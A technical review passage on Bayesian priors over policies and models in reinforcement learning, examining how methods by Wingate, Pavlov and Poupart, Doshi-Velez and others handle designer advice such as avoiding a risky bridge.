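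The prior worked well as a search guide in simulation. Their first experiment used a simple maze in which moving north was usually right. The search found good policies fastest with a prior biased towards north, and they called a prior biased towards south "disastrous". They also tried a hierarchical prior, which lets the search learn the bias as it goes. It began no better than an unbiased prior but soon did almost as well as the north-biased one. This flexibility would be unwelcome if a designer had meant "avoid south" as a precaution, because the search would unlearn it as soon as southward policies earned more.

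The second maze had large open rooms, and the agent could sense only whether there was a wall on each of its four sides. The prior therefore included a finite-state controller, a small set of internal states that act as memory. One version of the prior also included motor primitives, which are reusable sequences of moves such as four steps north and two west. An extra reward guided the search towards the goal. When this reward covered the whole maze, the primitives made results slightly worse. When Wingate and colleagues removed it from the second half, policies without primitives stopped where the guidance ended, but those with primitives consistently reached the goal.

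The last experiment compared four priors, with and without a controller and with and without sharing of primitives, on a simulated snake with ten segments and nine joints. No human who tried the simulator could move the snake at all. The prior with both a controller and sharing did best on average, and it was the only one to get the snake through the whole maze within 10,000 search steps. It did so in its best run, which had a return of 33, but average returns stayed in single figures.

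Later work keeps the basic idea and changes the inference. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) calls weighting policies by the exponential of expected reward the prevailing approach. The word "expected" matters when outcomes are random. If a crossing succeeds half the time, both routes have an expected reward of 1 and should get equal weight. A program that exponentiates the reward of each trip and then averages would favour the riskier route, giving crossing about 1.5 times the weight of walking, because the exponential magnifies the reward of 2 from a successful crossing.

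*Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains* (2020) notes that the original method didn't address non-deterministic environments or stochastic policies, and proposes nesting one inference inside another to handle stochastic domains. It also criticizes a variant in *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (2015), which learns by adjusting the parameters of the "prior" to increase reward. If those parameters contain a safety preference, the optimization can change it.

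Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, keeps ordinary expected return as the objective and infers a posterior over deterministic policies. The agent chooses each action in proportion to the posterior probability of the policies that select it, so it occasionally takes actions that only a few reasonably good policies select.

### Grammars and programs

A grammar is a good choice when the designer expects useful behaviour to consist of parts that recur across tasks. *Compositional Policy Priors* generates policies the way a grammar generates sentences. In its maze experiment, a policy is one or more steps, each with a direction and a count from 1 to 5. If every option is equally likely, a particular one-step policy has probability 1/40 and a particular two-step policy has probability 1/1600, so the prior favours short policies.

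An adaptor grammar adds a preference for reuse. If the agent has used a part in J of its N previous choices, it reuses that part with probability (J − b)/(g + N), where the designer chooses b and g. With b = 0 and g = 1, a part that accounts for all nine previous choices has a 90% chance of being chosen next. Fragment grammars can also store incomplete parts, such as "move five squares in some direction".

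Wingate and colleagues replace exp(V) with an estimate of how likely a plan is to beat every plan tried so far. They assume that plans that share sequences of actions have similar values. A plan with one excellent result can therefore score poorly if similar plans did badly, which gives some protection against overrating a plan because of a lucky crossing.

Wingate and colleagues tested transfer on eleven mazes, building the harder ones from pieces of the easier ones. They gave the agent optimal policies for the earlier mazes, and learning from these made it much more likely to propose good plans for the later ones. It learned that moves came in fives and that south and east were usually the right directions. Transfer hurt slightly on the second maze, because the agent had so far learned only to go east and this maze required going south. Since the supplied policies were all optimal, the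 experiment doesn't show what happens when the agent reuses parts of a bad policy.

Programs can express conditions as well as sequences. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Imitation Learning with Disjunctions of Conjunctions of Programs*, represent a policy as a logical formula that is true or false for each state and action. The policy gives equal probability to the actions for which the formula is true and zero to the rest. A grammar over the programs makes simple formulas more likely. In five grid games, the policies they inferred from at most eight demonstrations per game generalised to new instances that looked quite different.

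Giving an action zero probability in one formula does not ban it, because the agent averages over up to 25 candidate policies and the average allows any action that at least one of them allows. To rule out crossing, the designer would have to add "this action is not crossing" to every alternative in every formula. That might leave some states with no permitted action, so the designer would also need to supply a safe default.

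A prior's effect also depends on how the agent uses it. In a further test, Silver and colleagues combined a policy inferred from one demonstration with Q-learning, which estimates Q from experience. The inferred policy sped up learning, but it chose only the exploratory actions, which were 10% of the total. The agent chose the rest using its own Q estimates, so it could still take an action that the formula excluded.

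A designer who already has a set of trusted policies can restrict the prior to those. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015) give an agent a library of stored policies and a belief about which familiar task a new one resembles. The agent runs one policy for a whole episode, updates the belief from what it observes, and chooses again. They designed the method for short tasks, such as sending drones to look for poachers before the poachers leave. If no policy in the library ever crosses a particular bridge, the agent won't cross it, however its belief changes. The paper measures regret against the best policy in the library, so its measure excludes the reward lost by leaving out a better policy.

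### Language models as ready-made priors

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people do things, so they are convenient priors when there is no time to write one by hand. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024), a language model generates k candidate actions for the current state, and the agent samples from them with weights based on a learned Q function. This applies Bayes' rule to one action at a time, with the language model as the prior and the Q-values as the likelihood.

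The prior restrains the agent less as k, the number of proposed actions, increases. Suppose the language model gives crossing a probability of 3.8%. Crossing then appears among five independent proposals 18% of the time, and among twenty 54% of the time. Once it is on the list, the agent will choose it if its Q-value is high enough. A larger k helps the agent find good actions to which the language model gives too little probability, but it also gives the agent more chances to pick a bad action to which the model correctly gives a low probability.

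*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) works with vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each prompt produces a different policy, so a distribution over prompts is in effect a distribution over policies. The method samples prompts, runs the resulting policies, and uses a vision-language model to revise the distribution based on the results. The paper compares this to posterior sampling. Its experiments, which include real manipulation tasks, test whether other prompts can succeed where the standard one fails.

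"Stay off the bridge" is easy to write as a prompt, but the robot may not follow it. If the revision step favours prompts that lead to success, it could also drop this instruction for making success less likely.

### Permission needs memory

The table compares how a designer could express the three pieces of advice in each form.

| Form of prior | Never cross | Crossing is worse than walking | Cross only after permission |
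|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | delete the action in that state | give crossing a lower mean | record permission in the state, then delete crossing where it is absent |
| Soft-max from rewards | impossible with finite rewards | favour rewards that rank crossing lower | impossible with finite rewards |
| Grammar for fixed plans | remove the rule that produces the action | make that rule less likely | impossible, because the plan ignores the answer |
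| Logical programs | exclude crossing from every formula | make formulas that allow crossing less likely | require visible permission in every formula that allows crossing |
| Policy library | store no policy that crosses | only indirectly, through the belief about tasks | store only policies that check for permission |
| Language model proposals | filter crossing out of the proposals | use a prompt that discourages crossing | filter out crossing until a record shows permission |

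The last column is difficult because the bridge may look the same whether or not the warden gave permission an hour ago. A policy that depends only on the present state must then give crossing the same probability in both cases, so the agent either never crosses, even with permission, or may cross without it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf define policies more generally, so that an action can depend on all earlier states and actions, and "only after permission" needs a policy of this kind.

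The designer can avoid this by adding a permission flag to the state. The rule then becomes "never cross when the flag is off", which brings back the problem of expressing an absolute ban. The flag also doubles the number of states that need counts. If permission lasts for ten steps, the flag needs eleven values, one for each number of steps remaining and one for no permission. A finite-state controller could store permission instead, but the designer would have to fix which internal state means "allowed". Otherwise, the search may use the controller's memory for something else.

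The other two rules can also need memory if the agent can't tell where it is. Wingate and colleagues' second maze has only 16 possible observations, so many places look identical. A policy that depends only on the current observation can't follow "never go north at this junction" without also never going north anywhere else that looks the same.

Even with memory, the rule restricts only what happens after permission. An agent could pester the warden until he gives in, or interfere with the sensor that sets the flag, and still comply. A designer who objects to this must also restrict how the agent obtains permission.

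## Combining the two priors by solving constraints

Once a designer has written both priors, the agent still needs a single belief from which to choose its actions. Pavlov developed two ways to build one in his 2008 thesis. Both turn the priors into constraints and look for a belief that comes as close as possible to meeting them. Poupart and Pavlov condensed the methods into a short paper, which NIPS's *Schedule* (2008) lists as a poster at a workshop on model uncertainty and risk.

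### The loss that connects the priors

The model prior is about outcomes and the policy prior is about actions, so the designer needs something that relates the two. In their one-page abstract, Pavlov and Poupart start from the intuition that a policy and an environment belong together if the policy earns a high reward there. Pavlov makes this precise with a loss:

L(θ, π) = maxₛ [ V*(θ, s) − V(θ, π, s) ]

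V*(θ, s) is the best value achievable from state s if θ is the true model, and V(θ, π, s) is the value of following policy π from s. The loss is the largest gap between these two values in any state, and it is zero if π is optimal for θ. It follows from the rewards and Bellman's equation, so no expert has to supply it. For a single trip to the bridge, walking round has a loss of 0 if θ = 0.2 and 0.6 if θ = 0.8. Crossing has a loss of 0.6 if θ = 0.2 and 0 if θ = 0.8.

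Pavlov admits that the maximum can be unfair to a policy whose only serious mistake happens in a state that the agent almost never reaches. He considers averaging over states or measuring the shortfall only from the starting state, but keeps the maximum because it gives an upper bound. A designer who worries about accidents should also prefer the maximum, since an average could give a low loss to a policy that goes wrong only in rare emergencies. But the loss depends only on reward, so if the reward function leaves out the danger to passers-by, a policy that endangers them can have a loss of zero.

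### A joint belief over models and policies

The first method represents the belief as a joint mixture of Dirichlets:

B(θ, π) = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ · βᵢ(θ) · βⱼ(π)

Each βᵢ(θ) is an unnormalised Dirichlet over transition models with its own counts nᵢ, and each βⱼ(π) is one over policies with counts mⱼ. The weight cᵢⱼ expresses how strongly model component i and policy component j go together. If P₀ stands for the designer's priors, the belief should satisfy three constraints:

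For every θ: ∫ B(θ, π) dπ = P₀(θ)

For every π: ∫ B(θ, π) dθ = P₀(π)

For every θ, π and π′: if L(θ, π) ≥ L(θ, π′), then B(θ, π) ≤ B(θ, π′)

Summing the belief over policies must give the model prior, and summing it over models must give the policy prior. The last line requires that, under any given model, a policy with a larger loss has no more belief than a policy with a smaller one.

In a version of the bridge example with only two policies, always walk and always cross, the model prior assigns 50% to each value of θ. The table shows beliefs for two different policy priors.

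| Policy prior | θ = 0.2, walk | θ = 0.2, cross | θ = 0.8, walk | θ = 0.8, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% walk, one solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 70% walk, another solution | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% walk, closest fit | 0.62 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Both 70% rows satisfy every constraint exactly but produce different agents. Suppose the agent becomes certain that θ is 0.2 and picks its policy from the belief that remains. With the top row's belief, it never crosses, but with the lower row's, it keeps crossing on 10% of its trips indefinitely. The ordering rule ranks the policies but doesn't specify how far apart they should be, so the constraints don't determine which agent the designer gets.

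With this model prior, the probability of walking can be at most 75%, so no belief can satisfy all the constraints if the policy prior sets it at 99%. Pavlov expects experts to contradict themselves in this way, so he adds a slack variable ε. Each constraint may miss its target by up to ε, and the method finds the belief with the smallest ε. Here the smallest ε is 0.12, and the resulting belief raises the probability of θ = 0.2 from 50% to 62% and cuts the probability of walking from 99% to 87%. A designer who left a 1% chance of crossing gets an agent that crosses on 13% of its first trips. If the 99% was a precaution, the method has weakened it only because it conflicted with the model prior.

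The ordering rule also weakens safety preferences when following them would not increase loss. If two policies have the same loss under every model, the rule requires equal belief in both. Suppose two routes always have the same loss and the designer gives 99% to the one that avoids a school. The closest fit then gives that route only 66%.

### Fitting the components and weights

With continuous probabilities, nobody can check the constraints for every model and every policy. The unknown counts are also exponents, which makes the equations hard to solve. Pavlov therefore samples models and policies uniformly at random and works in two stages.

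The first stage finds the counts. Taking logarithms turns a component's exponents into ordinary coefficients, so each sampled model θᵏ gives one linear equation:

log z + Σ n(s, a, s′) · log θᵏ(s, a, s′) ≈ log P₀(θᵏ)

Here z is a constant that accounts for the normalisation. Least squares gives the counts that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The program then subtracts the fitted component from the prior and shifts the remainder upwards until every value is at least 1, so that its logarithms are defined. It fits another component to the result, and repeats this process until the error falls below a threshold. The same procedure, applied to the policy prior, gives the policy counts.

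The second stage finds the weights that minimise ε. With the components fixed, the constraints are linear in cᵢⱼ and ε, so a linear program can do this. The program is large. With 100 sampled models and 100 sampled policies, the ordering rule alone requires comparing 4,950 pairs of policies under each model, or 495,000 comparisons in total.

Uniform sampling represents rare hazards poorly. If an action can either succeed or fail, only about 1% of uniformly drawn models give it a failure chance below 1%. A set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no such models, and the fit then has to extrapolate to the models that matter most for a rare accident.

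### Why this agent may never become optimal

At each step, the agent draws a policy component according to its weight, draws a policy from that component, and acts on it. When it observes a transition, it updates the model counts and the weights as in any mixture of Dirichlets. The policy counts mⱼ never change, so the agent learns about policies only through the weights. A policy component gains weight when the model components linked to it predict well.

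Pavlov gives two reasons why this isn't enough to reach the optimal policy. The designer's program fixes a finite set of policy components before learning starts, and perhaps none of them puts much probability on the optimal policy. Even if one does, the agent draws its policy from a distribution, so it sometimes gets a different one, however well it knows the environment. Removing both problems would require infinitely many components, each with infinite precision.

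The bottom row of the bridge table has the same defect. An agent that has become certain that θ is 0.8 still crosses on only 34% of its trips.

Fixed policy counts don't guarantee safety, even though evidence cannot reduce them. The weights can still move towards a component that favours crossing, and a component that disfavours crossing still sometimes allows it. The agent is therefore neither reliably cautious nor reliably efficient.

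The method has a more basic problem if each prior is a single Dirichlet distribution, as in Pavlov's own tests. The logarithm of a single Dirichlet density already has the form that least squares fits, so the first component should match the prior exactly and the procedure should stop there. With one model component and one policy component, there is a single weight, which cannot link good policies to the models that justify them. The agent would learn about its environment but never change its behaviour. Pavlov doesn't report how many components his agent had, so it is unclear whether this happened in his experiments.

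### A belief over models only

The second method splits the joint belief into B(θ) · P(π | θ). The conditional part comes directly from the loss:

P(π | θ) = exp(−t·L(θ, π)) / Σ exp(−t·L(θ, π′))

The sum is over the sampled policies π′. This part depends only on the rewards and Bellman's equation, so observations can't change it, and the agent only has to update B(θ).

The number t controls how strongly the formula favours policies with small losses. Pavlov calls it a temperature and says that lower values make the distribution more peaked, but in the printed formula higher values do. If θ = 0.8, the policy of walking round has a probability of 35% when t = 1 and 5% when t = 5.

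He reports a good balance with t at about 500, which is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. In his test world, the reward reaches 10 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so values can approach 1,000 and losses can run into the hundreds. Multiplying the loss by 500 would reduce a policy's weight by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰ for a loss of just 1, while dividing it by 500 would reduce the weight by a factor of about 1.2 for a loss of 100. The program therefore probably divided by t, which would also fit the remark about temperature. Poupart and Pavlov print the same formula, so anyone who implements it from either text should first check the direction of t's effect.

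To find B(θ), a linear program first assigns a probability pₖ to each sampled model so that the resulting probabilities of policies match the policy prior as closely as possible. Least squares then fits a mixture over models to two targets at once, the original model prior and the new pₖ. (A linear program can easily set some pₖ to zero, which has no logarithm, and Pavlov doesn't say what he did about that.)

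Each target contributes the same number of equations, so the first fit approximates the average of their logarithms. This gives the expert on the environment and the expert on behaviour equal influence, however much each knows. Suppose the model prior has exponents of 14 and 6 for some action, while the policy prior is uninformative and leads to equal pₖ. The first fit then halves the exponents to 7 and 3. Later components may correct this, but vague advice about behaviour shouldn't weaken good knowledge of the environment at all.

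### What happens to the advice

Suppose that t makes each model's best policy almost certain, and that the policy prior gives 99% probability to walking round. The linear program can match this only by giving θ = 0.2 a probability of 99%. If the model prior gives θ = 0.2 a probability of 50%, averaging the logarithms of the two distributions and rescaling gives 91%, so the advice to walk round has led to a 91% belief that the bridge is bad.

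The designer can then give this belief to BEETLE or another Bayesian learner. Poupart and Pavlov claim that their method inherits the learner's convergence guarantees. BEETLE, as Poupart and colleagues define it, plans from a belief about transition models and has no separate input for a preferred policy, so the agent treats the advice like any other belief about the bridge. If it sees two people cross safely, its belief in θ = 0.8 rises from 9% to 62%, and crossing becomes the better choice.

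This is sensible if the advice was really a report on the condition of the bridge, and two safe crossings should then count against the advice. But if the designer had some other reason for keeping the agent off, the method wrongly treats the advice as evidence about the bridge and gives the agent a false belief, with the same side effects as exaggerating the danger by hand.

Some advice doesn't correspond to any belief about the environment. Suppose that asking the warden for permission reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 and that he always agrees. Crossing without asking then always yields 0.1 more than asking first, so asking first is never optimal. A designer who wants the agent to ask anyway gives that policy a prior probability of 90%, and gives 5% each to walking round and crossing without asking.

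With t = 5, the printed formula gives the policy of asking first a probability of 37% if θ = 0.8 and 3% if θ = 0.2. The linear program's closest match to the advice puts 98% on θ = 0.8 and still misses by 0.54. After averaging with a 50% model prior, the agent is 87% sure that the bridge is sound, so it crosses without asking, even though the designer meant the advice as a precaution.

A designer who looked at the large error would at least see that there was a problem. Pavlov also proposes a consistency measure, ζ, which compares the model prior with the beliefs implied by the policy prior. But neither number helps the agent follow the advice.

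### Tests in a world with two states

Pavlov tested both methods in a world with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2. Any action in s2 earns 10, so the agent should get there and stay. In s1, a1 has a 30% chance of reaching s2 and a2 has a 50% chance. The optimal policy takes a2 in s1 and a1 in s2.

The model prior was fairly concentrated for a1, with exponents of 14 for staying in s1, 6 for moving from s1 to s2, 8 for staying in s2, and 2 for moving from s2 to s1. Every exponent for a2 was 1. Pavlov combined this prior with three different policy priors.

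| Policy prior | Exponents in s1 (a1, a2) | Exponents in s2 (a1, a2) | Preferred actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1, 50 | 50, 1 | right in both states |
| Less consistent | 20, 1 | 10, 1 | wrong in s1, right in s2 |
| Inconsistent | 50, 1 | 1, 50 | wrong in both states |

In one experiment, Pavlov tested whether good advice about behaviour improves the agent's beliefs about the environment. He used the consistent prior to build a belief with the second method, drew 1,000 models from it, and measured their average Euclidean distance from the true model. Over 50 repetitions, the average distance was 0.5645, 21% less than the 0.7155 for models drawn from the model prior alone.

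The improvement makes sense because the agent already has a good idea of how often a1 leads from s1 to s2, and advice to prefer a2 in s1 implies that a2 leads to s2 more often. Poupart and Pavlov conclude that any good prior knowledge about policies will improve accuracy, but one test with strong and correct advice is weak evidence for such a general claim. Neither text reports the distance for the two policy priors that contained bad advice.

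In the next experiment, three agents acted for 100 steps. One used the joint belief, another used the belief over models together with BEETLE, and the third knew the optimal policy from the start. Pavlov gave the two learning agents the less consistent prior, which recommends the wrong action in s1. The agent with BEETLE earned reward at roughly the optimal rate from about step 15, but the agent with the joint belief never reached that rate.

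This shows that the second method can recover from some bad advice in a very small world, but not that the policy prior helped, because no agent used the model prior alone. Under the model prior, a2 is already on average the better way out of s1 (50% against 32%), and a1 the better way to stay in s2 (75% against 50%). An agent that planned for the average model would have started with the optimal policy, and the advice could only have misled it.

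If the agent with the joint belief had only one policy component, it took the worse action on 91% of its visits to s1 throughout the test, which would be enough to explain its failure. The published paper includes the same comparison, but Poupart and Pavlov describe only the consistent prior for this world. Unless they reran the test, their readers will think that the joint method failed when given correct advice.

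Pavlov also measured how long it takes to construct the belief in larger worlds, which were made by adding copies of s2. Both methods took less than 30 minutes for problems with close to 100 unknown probabilities. These are still small problems, since a world with only six states and two actions has 84 unknown probabilities.

### Larger tests with a prompting system

Poupart and Pavlov then tested the second method on a system that prompts a person through the steps of a task, much like the handwashing system in the BEETLE experiments. Two to seven variables describe the state of the task, the person changes them to reach a goal, and the system's actions are its prompts. The test problems had 36 to 8,192 states but only 18 to 128 unknown probabilities because the designers assumed they knew everything about the environment except the person's behaviour.

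Many people can do most of the steps by themselves, so the priors mildly favoured not prompting and the person acting correctly. These options had hyperparameters of 3, and the others had 1. The experiments didn't include a stronger prior from a caregiver.

The distance between the constructed belief and the true model grew with the size of the problem. Sampling more models and policies reduced this distance up to about 300 samples, after which it did not improve significantly. Poupart and Pavlov take this to mean that 300 samples are a good choice. It could also mean that uniform sampling was no longer producing useful samples. In a problem with just 20 states and two actions, a randomly drawn policy favours the better action in every state about once in a million draws. A set of 300 policies would then almost certainly contain nothing close to optimal, and the linear program would be comparing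 bad policies with each other.

Most of the computing time goes into calculating the loss, which requires a value function for every combination of model and policy. With 300 models and 300 policies, that is 90,000 value functions. According to the paper's analysis, the time grows with the square of the number of samples and the square of the number of states, so going from 36 states to 8,192 would multiply it by about 52,000.

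These tests measured beliefs and running times. Poupart and Pavlov didn't test whether the system gave better prompts, on the grounds that other researchers had already evaluated the learning algorithms that would use the belief. But those evaluations used other priors, and BEETLE's uneven results on the chain problem show how much a planner's performance can depend on the prior.

### Constraints that evidence can't soften

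A designer who trusts the advice may want to impose it as a hard constraint. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) derive such constraints on the transition model from records of a nearly optimal expert. They know the rewards but can't collect more data. In each state, they treat the actions the expert took as valid and all others as invalid. Under every model in the agent's belief, each valid action must be worth more than each invalid one by at least a chosen margin, and the values of the valid actions must be within that margin of each other.

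For example, suppose a guide always walks round the bridge and the margin is 0.1. Crossing is worth 2θ on average and walking is worth 1, so 2θ can be at most 0.9 and θ at most 0.45. No number of safe crossings can raise the estimate of θ above 0.45, whereas two were enough to overturn the advice in Pavlov's second method.

Hard constraints make sampling more difficult because nearly every model drawn from the ordinary Dirichlet belief breaks one, as with Sunmola's tight bounds. Benac and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of models in long, directed steps, and reflect the path whenever it hits a constraint. They report that their method made better decisions than earlier ones in tests on artificial worlds and on intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure.

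The shape of the permitted region can also cause difficulties. In *Automated Refinement of Bayes Networks' Parameters based on Test Ordering Constraints*, Khan, Poupart and Agosta (2011) showed that an expert's choices of which diagnostic test to run next imply non-convex constraints on the diagnostic model's probabilities. This means a point halfway between two acceptable models may be unacceptable, and a linear program can't represent such a region directly. Pavlov's second method avoids the problem by assigning probabilities to a list of sampled models, but it depends on having sampled the right ones.

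The method of Benac and colleagues also assumes that the expert had good reasons, because it treats any action that never appears in a state's records as bad. If the guide avoids the bridge because of a fear of heights, the constraint permanently excludes the true value of θ. Even a correct constraint restricts only the agent's beliefs, so the agent may still cross the bridge if the reward for crossing is higher.

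## Combining the two priors by using an expert's demonstrations

Pavlov's methods require a fully specified policy prior. Often nobody can provide one, but an expert can demonstrate the task to the agent. In 2010, Doshi-Velez and colleagues published a way to combine such demonstrations with the agent's own experience. Because the expert knows the world, the method treats the expert's actions as evidence about it.

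Doshi-Velez expands on this work in the thesis *Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains* (2012), and finds it "somewhat strange" to put separate priors on the model and on the optimal policy. Once the agent knows the model, it can compute the optimal policy, so a policy prior that still favours other policies only makes the agent perform worse. Pavlov's joint belief had this defect. In the 2010 method, the policy prior affects only the agent's belief about the world, and the agent then plans from that belief.

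### From the expert's policy to a belief about the world

The designer supplies a model prior g_M(M) over possible worlds and a policy prior g_π(π) over the policies an expert might use. A world M here includes its rewards and what the agent can observe, as well as its transition probabilities. A link function f_M(π) expresses how well a policy fits a world. The joint prior is the product of all three:

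p(M, π) ∝ f_M(π) · g_π(π) · g_M(M)

Adding this up over every policy gives the prior over worlds:

p(M) ∝ g_M(M) ∫ f_M(π) g_π(π) dπ

If the expert always plans perfectly, f_M puts all its weight on plan(M), the optimal policy for M. Every other policy drops out of the integral, which leaves

p(M) ∝ g_π(plan(M)) · g_M(M)

A world therefore starts with a high probability if both the world and its best policy are plausible. Doshi-Velez and colleagues favour worlds with few states and favour policies that need little memory, so their joint prior favours simple worlds that are also easy to control.

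In the bridge example, if each value of θ has a probability of 50% and walking round has a probability of 99%, the formula gives a 99% probability that θ = 0.2. Pavlov's second method gave only 91% from the same inputs because it averaged the two sources instead of multiplying them.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues introduce f_M(π)g_π(π) as the distribution of the expert's policy in a given world, but they don't rescale it to add up to 1 within each world. If they had, the policy prior would have had no effect on p(M). A perfect planner, for example, has one possible policy in each world, which would have probability 1 however odd it looked. Because they leave the product unscaled, the policy prior makes worlds with simple solutions more probable before the expert has done anything.

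Demonstrations add a further factor. The outcomes in the agent's history and the expert's history, meaning the observations and rewards, show how the world behaves. The expert's actions also show which policy the expert was following, whereas the agent's own actions carry no such information. If D stands for both histories,

p(M | D) ∝ p(outcomes | M) · g_M(M) · ∫ p(expert's actions | π) g_π(π) f_M(π) dπ

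If we assume the guide plans perfectly, a single trip on which the guide walks round the bridge eliminates θ = 0.8, because a guide who knew the bridge was sound and wanted the reward would not have walked round it.

### Three ways to compute the belief

Nobody can evaluate this formula for every world, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose three methods that use samples.

The reweighting method treats all policies as equally likely beforehand. It samples worlds using the outcomes alone, computes the optimal policy for each world, and weights the world by the probability that this policy would have produced the expert's actions. This requires solving a planning problem for every sample. As Doshi-Velez points out, the method fails if none of the sampled worlds has an optimal policy close to the expert's, since they all then seem equally implausible. If 1% of draws would produce a suitable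 world, a set of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none. The method can also fail when the expert makes mistakes. If the optimal policy is deterministic, a single mistake gives the true world a weight of zero, and an expert who errs on 1% of steps makes at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step episodes.

The second method adds the policy prior. Its strict version multiplies each world's weight by g_π(plan(M)), which requires just as much computation and handles the expert's mistakes just as poorly. The looser version replaces the perfect planner with f_M(π) ∝ exp(V(π | M)), where V(π | M) is the policy's value in world M. It samples worlds based on the outcomes and policies based on the policy prior and the expert's actions, then weights each world by the sum of exp(V) over the sampled policies. With 50 worlds and 50 policies, that takes 2,500 evaluations. This version allows for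 an imperfect expert, but it samples worlds and policies independently, so in a large problem few of the sampled policies may suit any of the sampled worlds.

With the formula as printed, the agent also learns nothing when the expert avoids a risk. If the guide always walks, the sampled policies walk too, and walking is worth 1 whether θ is 0.2 or 0.8, so both worlds get the same weight. The agent does learn if the guide always crosses the bridge, because the weights are then e^0.4 and e^1.6, and the odds that the bridge is sound rise by a factor of 3.3. Dividing by the total of exp(V) over all policies in each world, as in the soft-max rule, would correct this.

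The third method alternates between sampling a policy and sampling a world:

1. Given the current world, compute a near-optimal policy for it and convert that policy into imaginary counts. Add these to the policy prior's counts and the counts of the expert's actions, and draw a policy from the result.
2. Given that policy, propose a new world based on the outcomes. Accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, according to how well the policy fits the new world compared with the old one.
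3. Repeat, gradually increasing the number of imaginary counts and making the test of fit stricter.

Suppose the guide has walked 10 times, the prior gives each action a count of 1, and crossing is optimal in the current world. With 5 imaginary counts for crossing, the policy crosses 35% of the time on average. With 100, it crosses 90% of the time, and the guide's record has little effect. The sampler therefore has to find a world that explains the guide's behaviour while the imaginary counts are still small. Doshi-Velez admits that the results are sensitive to the schedule for increasing these counts. The sampler may also accept very few proposed worlds if their source is poor.

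This method measures fit by the gap between the policy's value and the best value possible in that world, so avoiding the bridge counts as evidence again. But both texts print the fit as the exponential of a positive multiple of the squared gap, which would favour worlds where the expert did badly. An implementation needs a minus sign in the exponent.

All three methods produce a set of weighted worlds. The agent picks one world at random according to the weights and takes the best action for that world. In a policy-based version, it picks a policy instead and takes the action that policy prescribes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found this about as good as a much slower search, but it handles rare dangers badly. If crossing the bridge earns 2 in 90% of the sampled worlds and loses 100 in the rest, the expected reward for crossing is −8.2. An agent that averaged over the worlds would not cross,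 but an agent that picks one world at random crosses nine times out of ten.

### Priors over worlds and controllers of any size

The Dirichlet counts described earlier require the designer to know how many states there are. Doshi-Velez, in *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, removes this requirement with a prior that allows unlimited states but makes it likely that the agent spends most of its time in a few of them.

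The construction starts with a stick of length 1. A random fraction of the stick goes to the first state, a random fraction of the remainder to the second, and so on. At one common setting, the pieces have average lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. The length of each piece is the overall popularity of its state. Each combination of state and action then gets its own transition probabilities, which vary randomly around these popularities.

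The agent keeps a count for each state it has visited and a single count for all the others combined. For example, a prior worth eight imaginary observations might give counts of 4, 2 and 1 to three familiar states and 1 to all other states. After 12 observed moves to familiar states, the agent still assigns a 1 in 20 chance to reaching a new one. That chance shrinks with experience but never reaches zero, which avoids the problem of zero counts.

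To sample from this belief, the program draws a random threshold for each time step and ignores transitions with probabilities below it, which leaves a finite number to consider. It then samples a path through the hidden states, updates the counts along that path, and repeats.

In one test, the agent learned about a corridor of six cells in which only the two ends looked distinctive. At first it treated the middle as a single state, but it later inferred six states from the number of steps it needed. In another corridor, which split into upper and lower branches, it never separated the branches because they behaved identically. Treating them as the same saves effort, but the agent would also pool its records of the two branches if one contained a hazard it hadn't yet encountered.

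A model of a partially observable world takes actions as inputs and produces observations as outputs, while a finite-state controller takes observations and produces actions. In each internal state, or node, n, the controller chooses action a with probability π(a | n), and after observation o it moves to node n′ with probability β(n′ | n, o). The two structures are otherwise the same, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues swap the roles of actions and observations and reuse the infinite prior for policies. This prior favours controllers that use a few nodes, but the number of nodes can grow if the demonstrations require it.

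This preference for simple controllers lowers the prior probability of some cautious policies. A controller that crosses only after the warden has given permission needs at least two nodes, while one that always crosses needs only one. If each extra node halved a policy's prior probability, the agent would start with odds of two to one against a world where permission matters, other things being equal. Demonstrations can reverse this, but only if they show the expert waiting. If the warden had given permission before every demonstration began, a one-node controller would fit them all.

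### How well it worked

In the tests on standard problems, each learner had 2,500 interactions with the world, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues repeated every test ten times. Demonstrations arrived at random, more often as the trial went on, and stopped for the last quarter. According to Doshi-Velez, every learner received them, but the baseline, which used only the infinite prior over worlds, treated them as ordinary experience. Differences in score therefore show the value of knowing that an expert chose the actions.

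An experiment without demonstrations tested the policy prior alone. The agent moved through a grid of 26 states, and its moves succeeded 80% of the time. It could see nearby walls and the colour of its square, though the colour was irrelevant. The best policy was to go east until it hit a wall and then go south. The colours led the baseline to infer many states, none of which it could learn well, and these poor models also impaired the alternating method. Reweighting could do no better than the baseline because there was no expert to match. The second method learned faster than the baseline because it favoured worlds with simple solutions.

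Another experiment used deliberately imperfect demonstrations with a simulated snake like the one in Wingate and colleagues' tests. In the paper, the expert is a reasonable controller that uses 16 basic movements, while in the thesis the demonstrations come directly from a path planner and use 20. Both report that the demonstrations improved the performance of the policy-based technique. The experts were only inefficient, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the expert is wrong about the world.

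The table gives the final rewards on ten standard problems. The last column is for a simpler learner that fits a single finite model by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the model.

| Problem | States | Baseline | Reweighting | With policy prior | Alternating | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | −20 | −10 | −2.3 | 1.6 | −20 |
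| Network | 7 | −11 | −12 | −0.4 | 11 | −4.7 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Follow | 26 | −5.9 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
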